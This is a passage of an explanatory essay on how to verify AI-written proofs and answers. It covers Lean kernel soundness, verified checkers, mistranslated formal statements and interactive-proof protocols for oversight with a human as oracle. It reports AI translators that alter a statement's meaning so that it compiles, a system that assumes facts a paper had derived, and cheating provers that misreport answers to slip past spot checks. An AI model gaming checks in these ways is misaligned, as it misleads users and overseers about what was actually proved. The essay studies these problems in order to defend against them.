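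They reject another proposal, to restrict the programming features that made the July attack possible. De Moura points out that an attacker can avoid those features by writing a compiled proof file directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad proofs by itself, whatever program produced them. Likewise, because soundness is defined over every prover, the verifier may rely on what it receives but not on how the prover made it.

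### A verified kernel and the regress

A more ambitious defence is to prove that the kernel is correct. Breitner first tried to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system. Such a checker might still have bugs, but every proof it accepted would come with its own justification. It was too slow, so Breitner turned to con-leche, a checker with a single proof, made in advance, that covers everything it could accept.

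de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes what this proof establishes. Whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, there is a model of them in set theory, meaning that one can interpret them all as true statements about sets. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche can't accept one. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche is also fast. It checks the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main library of about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds, and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel does.

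But the official Lean kernel, which had several soundness bugs in 2026, checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. Relying on that proof seems circular if one needs con-leche because one doesn't trust the kernel.

Con-leche's reliability depends on the official kernel being right about only one proof, the consistency proof. The circle would be harmful if it depended on the kernel being right about every proof. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the kernel wrongly accepted the consistency proof, there is at most a 1 per cent chance that con-leche is unsound for this reason, however capable provers become and however many files they submit. Someone who later wants con-leche to accept a false theorem can't change the consistency proof, whereas they could choose any possible file to attack an unverified kernel.

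A kernel is also less likely to be wrong about an ordinary proof than about a hostile one. De Moura says that an attacker could reach the July bug, and those that Selsam's system found, only by using Lean's programming features to build unusual input. A mathematician who made an honest mistake would be very unlikely to trigger them. Claude wrote the proof, which complicates this, because under Lean's manual it would count as malicious if nobody had reviewed it. Breitner's supervision and the published outline of the argument provide some reassurance. A sceptic can get more by running the same file through nanoda or another kernel with a separate history. Running it through con-leche would not help much, since a checker that accepted everything would also accept a proof of its own correctness.

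Even a perfect check of the consistency proof has to rely on an assumption about set theory, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains roughly how much one has to assume. Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 that standard set theory can be encoded in the type theory on which Lean is based. A version of that type theory can also be encoded in set theory with additional, very large infinite sets. Someone who accepts those sets has no further reason to worry about this kind of logic.

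If set theory contained a contradiction, a sufficiently capable prover might find it and use it to prove anything. In that sense, con-leche isn't unconditionally secure against every prover. But the same contradiction would undermine much of ordinary mathematics, whether or not a machine had checked it. The soundness of the graph protocol requires much weaker assumptions, because proving it only involves counting the ways to shuffle a finite set of labels. A mathematician who doubted infinite sets could still accept that proof.

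The remaining worry is that the consistency proof covers only the source code, while a computer runs what a compiler produces from it. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler could insert a flaw that no one would find by reading a program's source code. Con-leche is written in Lean, so a fault in Lean's compiler or in its code for large numbers could still make it accept a bad proof. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and used another tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs go through different compilers, which are very unlikely to share a fault. Lean now also includes a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, whereas an ordinary program might continue and give a wrong answer.

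These measures still require trusting something, but each replaces one source of trust with several that would have to fail together. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers all accepted the 17-million-line proof released that November. The checkers ran on an inert export of the proof, so any hostile code in the original files could not interfere.

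## Whether the formal claim is the question that was asked

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement means what people take it to mean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a two-line example on the Xena blog that defines Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

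Lean compiles it anyway, because a statement only has to be meaningful to compile. But no proof of it could pass a sound kernel, so a prover would waste time trying to prove it, and anyone who waited for a proof would not be misled.

Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) uses the extreme value theorem as an example. By this theorem, a continuous function f on a nonempty, closed and bounded set of numbers reaches a maximum, so there is an x in the set with f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. If a translator instead writes that for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x), anyone can prove the statement by taking x = y. It holds even for f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where f has no maximum. Lean would accept the statement and the proof, and a reader who went by the theorem's name would think that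 Lean had confirmed the extreme value theorem.

So a proof rules out mistranslations that make the statement false, but not those that make it weak.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

Buzzard wrote the post in November 2026, a month after OpenAI released its 722 papers, to explain how much "checked in Lean" establishes when an AI wrote the code. He asks four questions in it.

1. Does the statement in Lean match the informal statement?
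2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

Kernel bugs affect only the fourth question. The second can be harder to answer than it sounds. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He would not make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, which required a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

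OpenAI's release shows why the first and third questions matter. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open in commutative algebra since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is instead the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive.

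OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and all 38 files may be correct. But someone who assumed that a paper with Lean code had a verified main theorem would be wrong for about one paper in eight. For many of the other papers, nobody had yet worked through all four questions when Buzzard wrote, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a Lean library of 17 million lines. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it met all four of Buzzard's criteria. The certification didn't require anyone to read the whole library, which nobody could have done in a day.

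The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. It is one line long: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor of the form −2(n + 1) for a natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so −2(n + 1) correctly gives −2, −4, −6 and so on. These are the "trivial" zeros, and the statement would be false if it didn't exclude them. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean has to return something everywhere, so the statement excludes 1 too.

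The next step was to check that Alpöge's library proved this statement and not one that only looked like it. In a library of that size, a familiar name could have an unexpected definition. Members of the community therefore wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and a mode of con-leche, compared the statement in that file with the theorem in Alpöge's library, and the two matched.

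Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records two further checks. The first showed that all 8,322 Mathlib files behind the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered a definition there. The second showed that the theorem relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a proof that assumes the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom.

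Several kernels then accepted the proof. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose AI had found the proof. A reader who distrusts this can repeat the checks, because the page gives the files, their digital fingerprints and the commands, and the fastest check takes under four minutes on a large machine. By the time of the certification, dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof.

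### Who writes the statement, and when

The Riemann hypothesis was a good case because someone other than the prover had fixed the statement before the proof existed. Suppose the claim a person has in mind is false, but each translation of it into Lean has a 4 per cent chance of being a weaker claim that the prover can prove. If someone else has already chosen the translation, the prover has a 4 per cent chance of success. If the prover can try 50 translations, and their mistakes are independent, its chance of finding one it can prove is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87 per cent.

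A system that keeps revising both the statement and the proof until Lean accepts them would carry out the same search, even without intending to deceive anyone.

In the sum-check protocol, the prover has to commit before the verifier draws a random number, whereas here the verifier's side has to commit to the claim before the prover starts work. Mathlib's definition could still have contained a mistake, but not one chosen to suit Alpöge's proof. Mathematicians also had their own reasons to look for mistakes in the definition.

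### The Navier–Stokes proof

People mostly want to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Readers of a mathematical paper often also want to know whether its argument is right, and a Lean proof of the same theorem may not settle that.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth solution in three dimensions can break down in finite time has been a Millennium Prize problem since 2000. OpenAI announced a proof that it can, and published a paper and a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that they differ.

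Their first example is Lemma 8.6 of the paper, which involves undoing a derivative. Let F be a smooth function on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined), with an average of zero. Let N be the derivative in a certain fixed direction, so that N⁻¹F is the zero-average function whose derivative in that direction is F. The lemma bounds the size of N⁻¹F and its first m derivatives, and the two versions need different information about F:

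- in the paper, bounds on F and its first m + 4 derivatives
- in Lean, bounds on F and its first m + 5 derivatives.

Both arguments split F into waves of different frequencies k, bound each wave, and sum the bounds. Each extra derivative of F that can be controlled improves the bound by a factor of about |k|. Taking m derivatives of the result loses m of these factors, and undoing N loses one more. This leaves terms that shrink like |k|⁻³ in the paper and |k|⁻⁴ in the Lean proof. Both sums are finite, because in two dimensions any power greater than 2 is enough. The Lean lemma is weaker because it assumes more, but it is sufficient for the rest of the Lean proof.

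The second example comes from a later step, which shows that two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds a term involving the pressure using only the size of the difference between the two solutions. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and the Lean proof uses a different argument.

Neither mismatch is evidence that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about its correctness. They object that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct", so the written argument still needs ordinary peer review. The theorem is still proved, but a mathematician who wanted to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere, with four extra derivatives, couldn't cite the Lean code to support it.

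A smaller example shows how such mismatches arise. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra for a Lean version of a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The bad proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct one. This was a good answer if the user was asking whether the inequality holds, but the successful check was misleading if they were asking whether their own proof worked.

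### What the ambiguity theorem rules out

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always translate mathematical text faithfully. Their argument relies on hidden assumptions that something exists.

Suppose a textbook lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂, …, each in n and k other variables. For some number e, it defines nₑ as the smallest n for which the equation pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, and sets rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1). It then remarks that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark assumes that nₑ exists. If the equation has a solution for every n, nₑ does not exist and rₑ is undefined.

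Lean can hide the problem. Suppose pₑ is x₁ + x₂ − n. Then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution, so nₑ doesn't exist. But Lean's function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets nₑ to 0 and rₑ to 1, and Lean accepts the remark as a theorem about a number that the textbook's definition leaves undefined.

The theorem is that, when k is at least 9, no program can determine for every e whether nₑ exists, even with a black box that solves the halting problem. More elaborate definitions make the task harder, without limit. So no program can respond to every such text with either a faithful translation or a correct report that none is possible.

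This limits what one program can do across an infinite family of texts, but it doesn't imply that any particular short statement is hard to translate. For x₁ + x₂ − n, it took one sentence to show that nₑ doesn't exist. The Riemann hypothesis contains no unresolved assumption of this kind, since the zeta function has a value everywhere except at 1 and Mathlib's statement excludes that point.

The theorem also applies only to a translator that must always give a verdict. A translator that translated the remark only after proving that nₑ exists would never make this mistake, but it would have to give up on some texts that make sense. That limitation may be acceptable, and it is similar to the way a sound verifier may reject true claims. A translator could also add the existence of nₑ to the formal statement as an explicit assumption, so that readers can see it and decide whether to accept it.

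### How often translations go wrong

Default values cause errors in practice too. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had eight AI systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. One statement was that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. It assumes that the matrices have inverses. One system's translation compiled but was false, because Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix without one as the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets the translation's conditions but doesn't contain the identity.

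That system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib and retry after an error message. It produced 198 translations that compiled, or 87 per cent of the 227. Two AI judges from different companies graded each one for faithfulness, and both gave high marks to 131. Three people examined the other 67 without knowing the judges' grades and confirmed 54 as real errors by majority vote, so at least 27 per cent of the translations that compiled were wrong. An expert reviewed 70 translations that both judges had accepted and agreed about 67, so the judges' approval was fairly reliable.

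When GPT-5.2 could see Lean's error messages and try again, more of its translations compiled, but a larger share of those were unfaithful. With no tools, it produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges rejected 9 of them (17 per cent). With error messages, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76 (37 per cent). To get a translation to compile, the agent sometimes changed its meaning.

*LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system for checking students' proofs, reports a similar effect. Experts judged that the system had unfaithfully translated 22 of 117 incorrect steps, where accuracy matters most, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. One common cause was a small slip by the student, such as leaving out a transpose and so multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean wouldn't compile the step as written, so the system corrected the mistake in its translation.

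These results support the view that robustness depends on the adversary's strength when a claim is translated into a formal statement, but not when the kernel checks the proof. More effort can produce more statements that compile but mean something other than the original claim, even though it can't get a false statement past a sound kernel.

Newer models seem to make far fewer of these errors. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, and more than 94 per cent of each model's translations compiled. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of them. Two newer models reviewed those 54 and attributed only 4 of the rejections to translation errors, but one reviewer was Opus 5.5, which was judging some of its own translations. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, and the textbooks are public, so both tested models may have seen them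 in training. The improvement is probably real, but the true error rate could be higher than these four cases suggest.

As translators improve, the judges' mistakes also matter more. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10 per cent of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of unfaithful ones. If 30 per cent of the translations are unfaithful, 79 per cent of its rejections are correct, but that falls to 8 per cent if only 1 per cent are unfaithful. In the second case, people who follow up every rejection will spend most of their time on false alarms.

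The second measurement is from Mohammad and Sheikh, who built a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of informal and formal statements. They made the unfaithful pairs by applying fixed rules, such as swapping "for every" with "there is" or dropping a condition. They also collected 384 translations by an AI system, and two experts labelled each one. The system's error rate on such real translations was 19.4 per cent.

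Mohammad and Sheikh's remedy is to test a translation by its consequences. A language model works out other claims that should follow from the informal statement or imply it, and Lean then tests whether the formal statement has the same relationships to those claims. For example, the correct extreme value theorem implies that a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a maximum, but the version with the phrases swapped doesn't. The system produced four candidates and kept the one that did best on these tests. When the candidates did badly, it tried again with a failed test as a hint. This reduced the error rate to 10.3 per cent, compared with about 14 per cent when the system picked the best candidate without hints.

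With false alarms held to 3 per cent, the method caught 89.6 per cent of the benchmark's unfaithful statements, and a language model acting as judge caught 63.3 per cent. Checking whether Lean could prove the statement caught only 41.2 per cent, as one would expect if many mistakes make statements weaker. Zhang and colleagues' figures deserve more weight than these, which come from a workshop paper that doesn't name the system it tested and whose breakdown of the benchmark adds up to 2,132 pairs instead of 2,183.

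### How much a person has to read

The obvious reply is that people can check the statement themselves. Miranda points out that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is beyond most people, but the theorem is short. A person doesn't have to follow every line of a proof that an AI wrote, only "the statement, the definitions, and the assumptions". This is a good reply for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is one line long, while the proof has 17 million lines.

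But even short statements by experts contain mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) describes ten months of work by a team that includes Buzzard. The team wrote Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 recent papers in a leading journal, and reviewed each statement in depth. When they then had AI models check the statements, the models found mistakes in 11, which the team fixed before publication.

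In another 7 cases, the Lean statement was fine but the published theorem was false as written because it omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. For instance, one inequality has the logarithm of a quantity on one side and fails when that quantity is 1, because the logarithm is then 0. The theorem needs the quantity to be at least 2. A literal translation of such a theorem would be unprovable, so someone has to decide what the mathematicians meant.

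A prover can exploit that decision. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that translated 20 research papers on optimisation into Lean. Every project compiled with complete proofs, but experts who compared the 494 formal items with the papers judged 21 of them unfaithful. The system normally settles on a statement before trying to prove it, but it can add assumptions after repeated failures. Sometimes this restores a condition that the paper took for granted. In one case, though, the system assumed key facts that the paper had derived. Lean accepts both kinds of change, and only someone who knows the paper can tell them apart.

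It isn't clear how far AI reviewers can take over this work. *M2F* (2026), an earlier paper on translating textbooks, uses models to sort statements but relies on a human expert for the final check, because the models that write and review statements may make the same mistakes. Bastounis and colleagues recount Meta's announcement that AI had translated 26 textbooks, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. A Lean user who looked through one of the books found no statement without a fatal error. But Browning and colleagues' models caught 11 mistakes that experienced people had missed. Using both human and AI reviewers is better than using either alone.

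Miranda's reply is weakest when Mathlib lacks the definitions a statement needs. Browning and colleagues chose their 50 papers mostly from the easiest to state. They rated all 207 papers the journal had published since 2020 on a five-point scale of difficulty, and formalised none of the 74 in the two hardest categories. In several areas, such as symplectic geometry, they say theorems are often "essentially impossible to even state right now".

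Someone can write the missing definitions, but then people have to check those too. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A mistake anywhere in those lines could change what the statement means, and a prover that had helped write them would have had many places to introduce one. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Later theorems would build on the faulty definitions.

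The classification of finite simple groups is a more advanced case, because a proof already exists. The theorem lists the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof whose statement is in Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems wrote. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the statement means, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

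That is good evidence against some mistakes. If the definition of one sporadic group described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and a sound kernel would reject any proof of it. But if the definition of an infinite family included groups that don't belong, the theorem would become easier to prove, and the proof would not reveal the mistake.

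## Whether the guarantee survives when answers depend on human judgement

For some questions, nobody can write a formal statement. Whether a contract clause is fair, or a summary misleading, depends on what a competent person would say about it. Chen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that drafts long legal contracts. A person would have to read every passage to find out whether a single draft is correct.

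Complexity theorists handle such questions by treating the person as an oracle, which anyone can question but nobody can look inside. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses, and a program submits each one to a lawyer and outputs "safe" if the lawyer approves them all. Nobody has a formula for the lawyer's opinions, but the claim that the program would output "safe" is either true or false, so a prover can try to convince a verifier of it. The verifier can also question the lawyer, but the lawyer's time is expensive, so the aim is to ask about far fewer than 1,000 clauses.

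### Why the PSPACE protocol needs a formula

The sum-check protocol ends with the verifier evaluating a polynomial at a random point, such as g(7, 10, 50) in the earlier example. The verifier could do that because it had a formula for g. If the lawyer's opinion is part of the formula, the verifier also needs that opinion at the random point, but the lawyer has none there.

Let x₁ be 1 if a contract has an arbitration clause and 0 if it doesn't. Let x₂ do the same for a penalty clause, and let O(x₁, x₂) be 1 if the lawyer would approve the contract and 0 otherwise. The lawyer can judge the four possible contracts, but there is no contract with x₁ = 7 and x₂ = 10. One can extend O to such points with the polynomial

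O(0, 0)(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + O(1, 0)x₁(1 − x₂) + O(0, 1)(1 − x₁)x₂ + O(1, 1)x₁x₂,

which gives the lawyer's answer whenever x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1. At the point (7, 10), over the field of 101 elements, it equals

54·O(0, 0) + 38·O(1, 0) + 41·O(0, 1) + 70·O(1, 1).

The verifier therefore needs all four of the lawyer's answers to compute one value. For contracts with 40 optional clauses, it would need more than a trillion answers.

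A cleverer protocol with one prover wouldn't help. Suppose the prover claims that the lawyer would approve every one of the 2⁴⁰ contracts that 40 optional clauses allow. If a formula decided which contracts were acceptable, the sum-check protocol could prove the claim by showing that the number of unacceptable contracts is zero. But suppose the lawyer would reject exactly one contract, picked at random. The prover can send the same messages that an honest prover would send if the lawyer approved them all. The verifier will see a difference only if it asks the lawyer about that one contract, and with 1,000 questions its chance of doing so is about one in a billion. A verifier that accepts the claim when it is true will therefore almost always accept it in this case too.

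In *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved a general result of this kind. If a coin toss decides each of the oracle's answers and every party can consult the oracle, then with probability 1 some problems in PSPACE have no interactive proof with one prover.

A result relativises if it stays true whenever every party is given the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues, in *Relativization*, trace the concept to a 1975 paper by Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay. Some theorists later conjectured that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds without one. Chang and colleagues refuted this by showing that IP differs from PSPACE for almost all oracles, though the two are equal without one. So the theorem's failure with an oracle is no reason to doubt it when the question has a formula.

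With human judgement, however, the oracle is part of the real problem. People can answer questions, but nobody can write a person down as a circuit, let alone evaluate one at a field element. Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have a rule, quoted by Chen and colleagues, that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

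Irving calls the rule a heuristic and allows exceptions. It is meant for cases where the verifier is something like a person. Other techniques will work where a stronger verifier is available, as with the self-proving models of Amit and colleagues. Irving would also welcome an application that broke the rule, because methods that don't relativise are often more powerful. A result that does relativise may still be useless, since an oracle can represent the limits of human intuition but not the limits of the AI system's own intuition.

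One way to use the exception is to replace the lawyer with a neural network trained to predict the lawyer's answers, since a network is a known formula. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) cites proof systems that can establish the output of even a large language model. This restores the guarantee, but it now covers the network's answer about the contract rather than the lawyer's. The network is also a learned judge, like the one that extra search misled in the best-of-N experiment.

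### When one answer can decide the result

A verifier might accept less than the PSPACE theorem provides. The program that checks the contract needs answers to only 1,000 questions, and the verifier would like to manage with 100.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that even this is impossible in general. For any t, some computations that ask t questions of a random oracle can't be checked with a number of questions that grows more slowly than t. The proof uses a computation whose output can change when a single answer does. The contract program is such a computation, because one bad clause makes the whole contract unsafe. If the lawyer would object to exactly one clause, a verifier that asks the lawyer about 100 of the 1,000 clauses, chosen at random, has a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

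The cheating prover in the proof runs the honest prover's program but changes one of the oracle's answers. Its messages are exactly what an honest prover would send if the oracle had given the changed answer, so the verifier can't find any inconsistency in the conversation. The verifier can detect the cheating only by asking the oracle the question whose answer was changed.

This prover needs no more computing power than an honest one, so the impossibility covers arguments as well as proofs, and assuming that the prover is weak doesn't help. The prover also doesn't need to see or alter anything it shouldn't. Since the adversary is neither strong nor well placed, neither reading of adversary-relativity describes this failure very well. Soundness against every prover is still possible if the verifier asks the lawyer about all 1,000 clauses, but then it doesn't need a prover.

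### Spot checks

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by restricting the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are changed. A prover then has to misreport more than that fraction of the answers to get a false output accepted, and a verifier can catch this by checking a random sample.

Suppose a bank has 100,000 clauses in its standard contracts, and the prover claims that the lawyer would approve at least 95 per cent of them. In fact the lawyer would approve 94 per cent. To support its claim, the prover has to produce a list of answers in which at least 1,000 rejections, or 1 per cent of the whole list, appear as approvals. The verifier picks clauses at random, asks the lawyer about each, and rejects if any answer differs from the list. The chance that 460 checks all miss the false answers is at most

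0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0098,

or just under 1 per cent. About 2,760 checks would bring it down to 2⁻⁴⁰. These numbers would be the same for a billion clauses.

The verifier only has to find one false entry in the prover's list. Without a prover, it could estimate the approval rate from a random sample, but it would need about 11,000 answers to tell 94 per cent from 95 per cent with the same reliability.

The verifier still needs many checks when the share of clauses the lawyer would approve is just below the threshold. If that share is 94.99 per cent, the prover needs only ten false answers, and the verifier needs about 46,000 checks for the same 1 per cent error. Any rule with a threshold has borderline cases like this, so the program is robust for some archives and not for others. Guan and colleagues accordingly define robustness for a particular input, whereas Chen and colleagues require it for every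 input of a given length.

The spot check covers only the lawyer's answers. The verifier must also confirm that the claimed output follows from the listed answers. This step needs no oracle, because the list replaces the lawyer and leaves an ordinary computation that ordinary proof systems can handle.

The prover must also fix its list before it learns which entries the verifier will check. Otherwise it could be truthful about those and lie about the rest. Chen and colleagues' four protocols deal with this in different ways.

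| Setting | Soundness | Questions to the oracle, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust computation, no question depends on an earlier answer | statistical | 1/ε |
| Robust computation, d successive levels of questions | statistical | d/ε |
| Robust computation, d successive levels of questions | computational | 1/ε |
| Any computation, but the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | computational | 1 |

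In the third protocol, the prover sends a hash of its list and later reveals the entries that the verifier picks. A prover that could break the hash could change entries afterwards, so the protocol is an argument. The second protocol uses a checksum instead. Many different lists have the same checksum, but lists that differ in only a few places never do. The rest of the protocol ensures that the prover's list is close to a correct one, and only one such list can match the checksum, however much computing power the prover has.

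The fourth protocol doesn't need robustness, because checking one random point is enough for low-degree polynomials, as in the sum-check protocol. It suits a database whose owner can extend the data to a polynomial and answer queries at field elements, but not a lawyer's judgement, which can't be queried that way.

Robustness is hard to achieve when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose a program's first question is which country's law governs a contract, and its next 1,000 questions are about that country's law. A prover that lies about the country can answer every later question truthfully and still reach the wrong result. Only one answer in 1,001 is false, so 460 random checks will probably miss it. To make this program robust, its designer would have to ask about the country in many different ways or make the result depend less on that one answer.

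Chiesa and colleagues suggest another way around the impossibility, which works even when one answer decides the result. The lawyer digitally signs each answer, and the prover shows that it holds signed answers that lead to the claimed output. The verifier can check this without asking the lawyer anything. But the method is only computationally sound, and the verifier has to trust the lawyer to sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key private. It also saves no human effort, because the lawyer has to answer all 1,000 questions. Even if an AI system could predict the lawyer's answers, it couldn't predict the signatures.

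### Rewinding the prover

When the prover is an AI model running on the verifier's own computer, the verifier can make it stick to one list by rewinding it to an earlier state before reading each entry. Guan and colleagues introduced this method in October 2026 as rewindable interactive proofs and compared it with Flock.

The prover first works out its list of answers, and the verifier saves the prover's state. The verifier then asks for one entry, say entry 17, and restores the saved state before asking for another, say entry 60,412. It does the same before each further request, so the prover only ever knows about the current one. The saved state fixes the prover's reply to every possible request, so the replies amount to a fixed list, even if the prover never wrote one out. The spot check therefore works without hashes or checksums.

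Even a prover with unlimited computing power can't get round this, because it can use only the single request it is given. Guan and colleagues show that rewindable proofs have the same power as proofs with several provers who can't communicate. Each restored copy of the model is like another prover that can't communicate with the rest.

The separation can fail in a similar way if the prover can keep notes that the verifier doesn't reset, and soundness then fails too. A model could note that the verifier had already asked for entry 17 and choose its next answer accordingly. Guan and colleagues describe their guarantee as weaker than the standard one because it covers only provers that the verifier can rewind. The verifier has to control all of the prover's memory, including any source of random numbers. This is hard to do for an AI agent with tools and network access, but much easier for a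 model that only produces text.

Guan and colleagues tested the resources their protocol requires on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small neural network that predicts the digit from only six pixels of an image and was right about 59 per cent of the time. For each image, a program queried the network on many random sets of six pixels and reported whether a majority of the outputs supported a given digit. The number of queries ranged from 256 to 2²⁶, or about 67 million.

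The verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries to reach a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, and this hardly changed with the size of the program. At the largest size, it made about 840,000 times fewer queries than the program itself. It needed so few because the programs were very robust. Altering the result would typically have required changing about 31 per cent of the answers, and 77 random checks would all miss that many false answers with probability below 2⁻⁴¹. If changing 1 per cent had been enough to alter the result, the verifier would have needed about 2,800 checks to reach the same soundness error.

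The verifier was faster than direct evaluation only for programs with more than about seven million questions. At the largest size, it took an eighth as long as direct evaluation, while the prover took about 60 times as long. This comparison understates the protocol's benefit, because the experiment looked up the network's answers in a table. If a person needed several minutes for each answer, the number of queries would matter far more than anything else.

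The experiment is good evidence about how much work checking takes, but little evidence about whether real tasks are robust, because Guan and colleagues kept only images for which the 256-question program gave the right answer and tolerated changes to at least an eighth of its answers. They acknowledge that a verifier could have estimated these majorities without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. The experiment didn't cover the cases where a prover becomes useful, which are when the margin is small, as in the bank's archive, or when the program does something more complicated than take a majority.

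### Whether people are robust oracles

Chen and colleagues think it is natural to assume robustness when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so a result that depends on every single answer wouldn't mean much. Designers can also add redundancy by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem which realistic tasks are robust.

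But evidence here has to be robust against both misreporting by the prover and mistakes by the lawyer. In the theorem, a false answer is one that differs from what the lawyer would say. The spot check catches a prover that misreports the lawyer, but it can't catch the lawyer's mistakes, because the verifier checks the list by asking the same lawyer.

Suppose the bank's program would give the right result even if 1 per cent of the answers were wrong, and the lawyer is wrong about 0.5 per cent of the clauses. A prover may need to misreport only slightly more than another 0.5 per cent to get a wrong result, so the verifier needs about 920 checks instead of 460. If the lawyer is wrong about more than 1 per cent, the result may be wrong even when the prover is honest, and more checks will not reveal the error.

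Majority votes help if people's mistakes are independent. If each of eleven lawyers is wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about 1.2 per cent of the time. But if one question in five misleads nearly every lawyer, the majority is wrong about 20 per cent of the time, however many lawyers vote. Rephrasing a question doesn't help much either if the lawyer has the same misconception each time.

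*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reason to expect mistakes of the second kind. In it, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI safety research is full of "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They expect this to produce convincing but wrong safety assessments even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. A post with the same title adds that existing oversight protocols have no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence. Votes from people who share a misconception are a simple example of correlated evidence.

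*Confirmation Bias* (2026), a conference paper on how people evaluate AI output, also reports that human biases can cause systematic errors. It reanalyses earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed, and concludes that the evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so past success may be a poor guide to how well human judges will evaluate stronger systems.

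People also don't meet Guan and colleagues' definition of an oracle, which is a function whose answer to a question doesn't depend on earlier questions. A lawyer who has just approved 200 similar clauses may read the next one less carefully, and may give a different answer about the same clause tomorrow.

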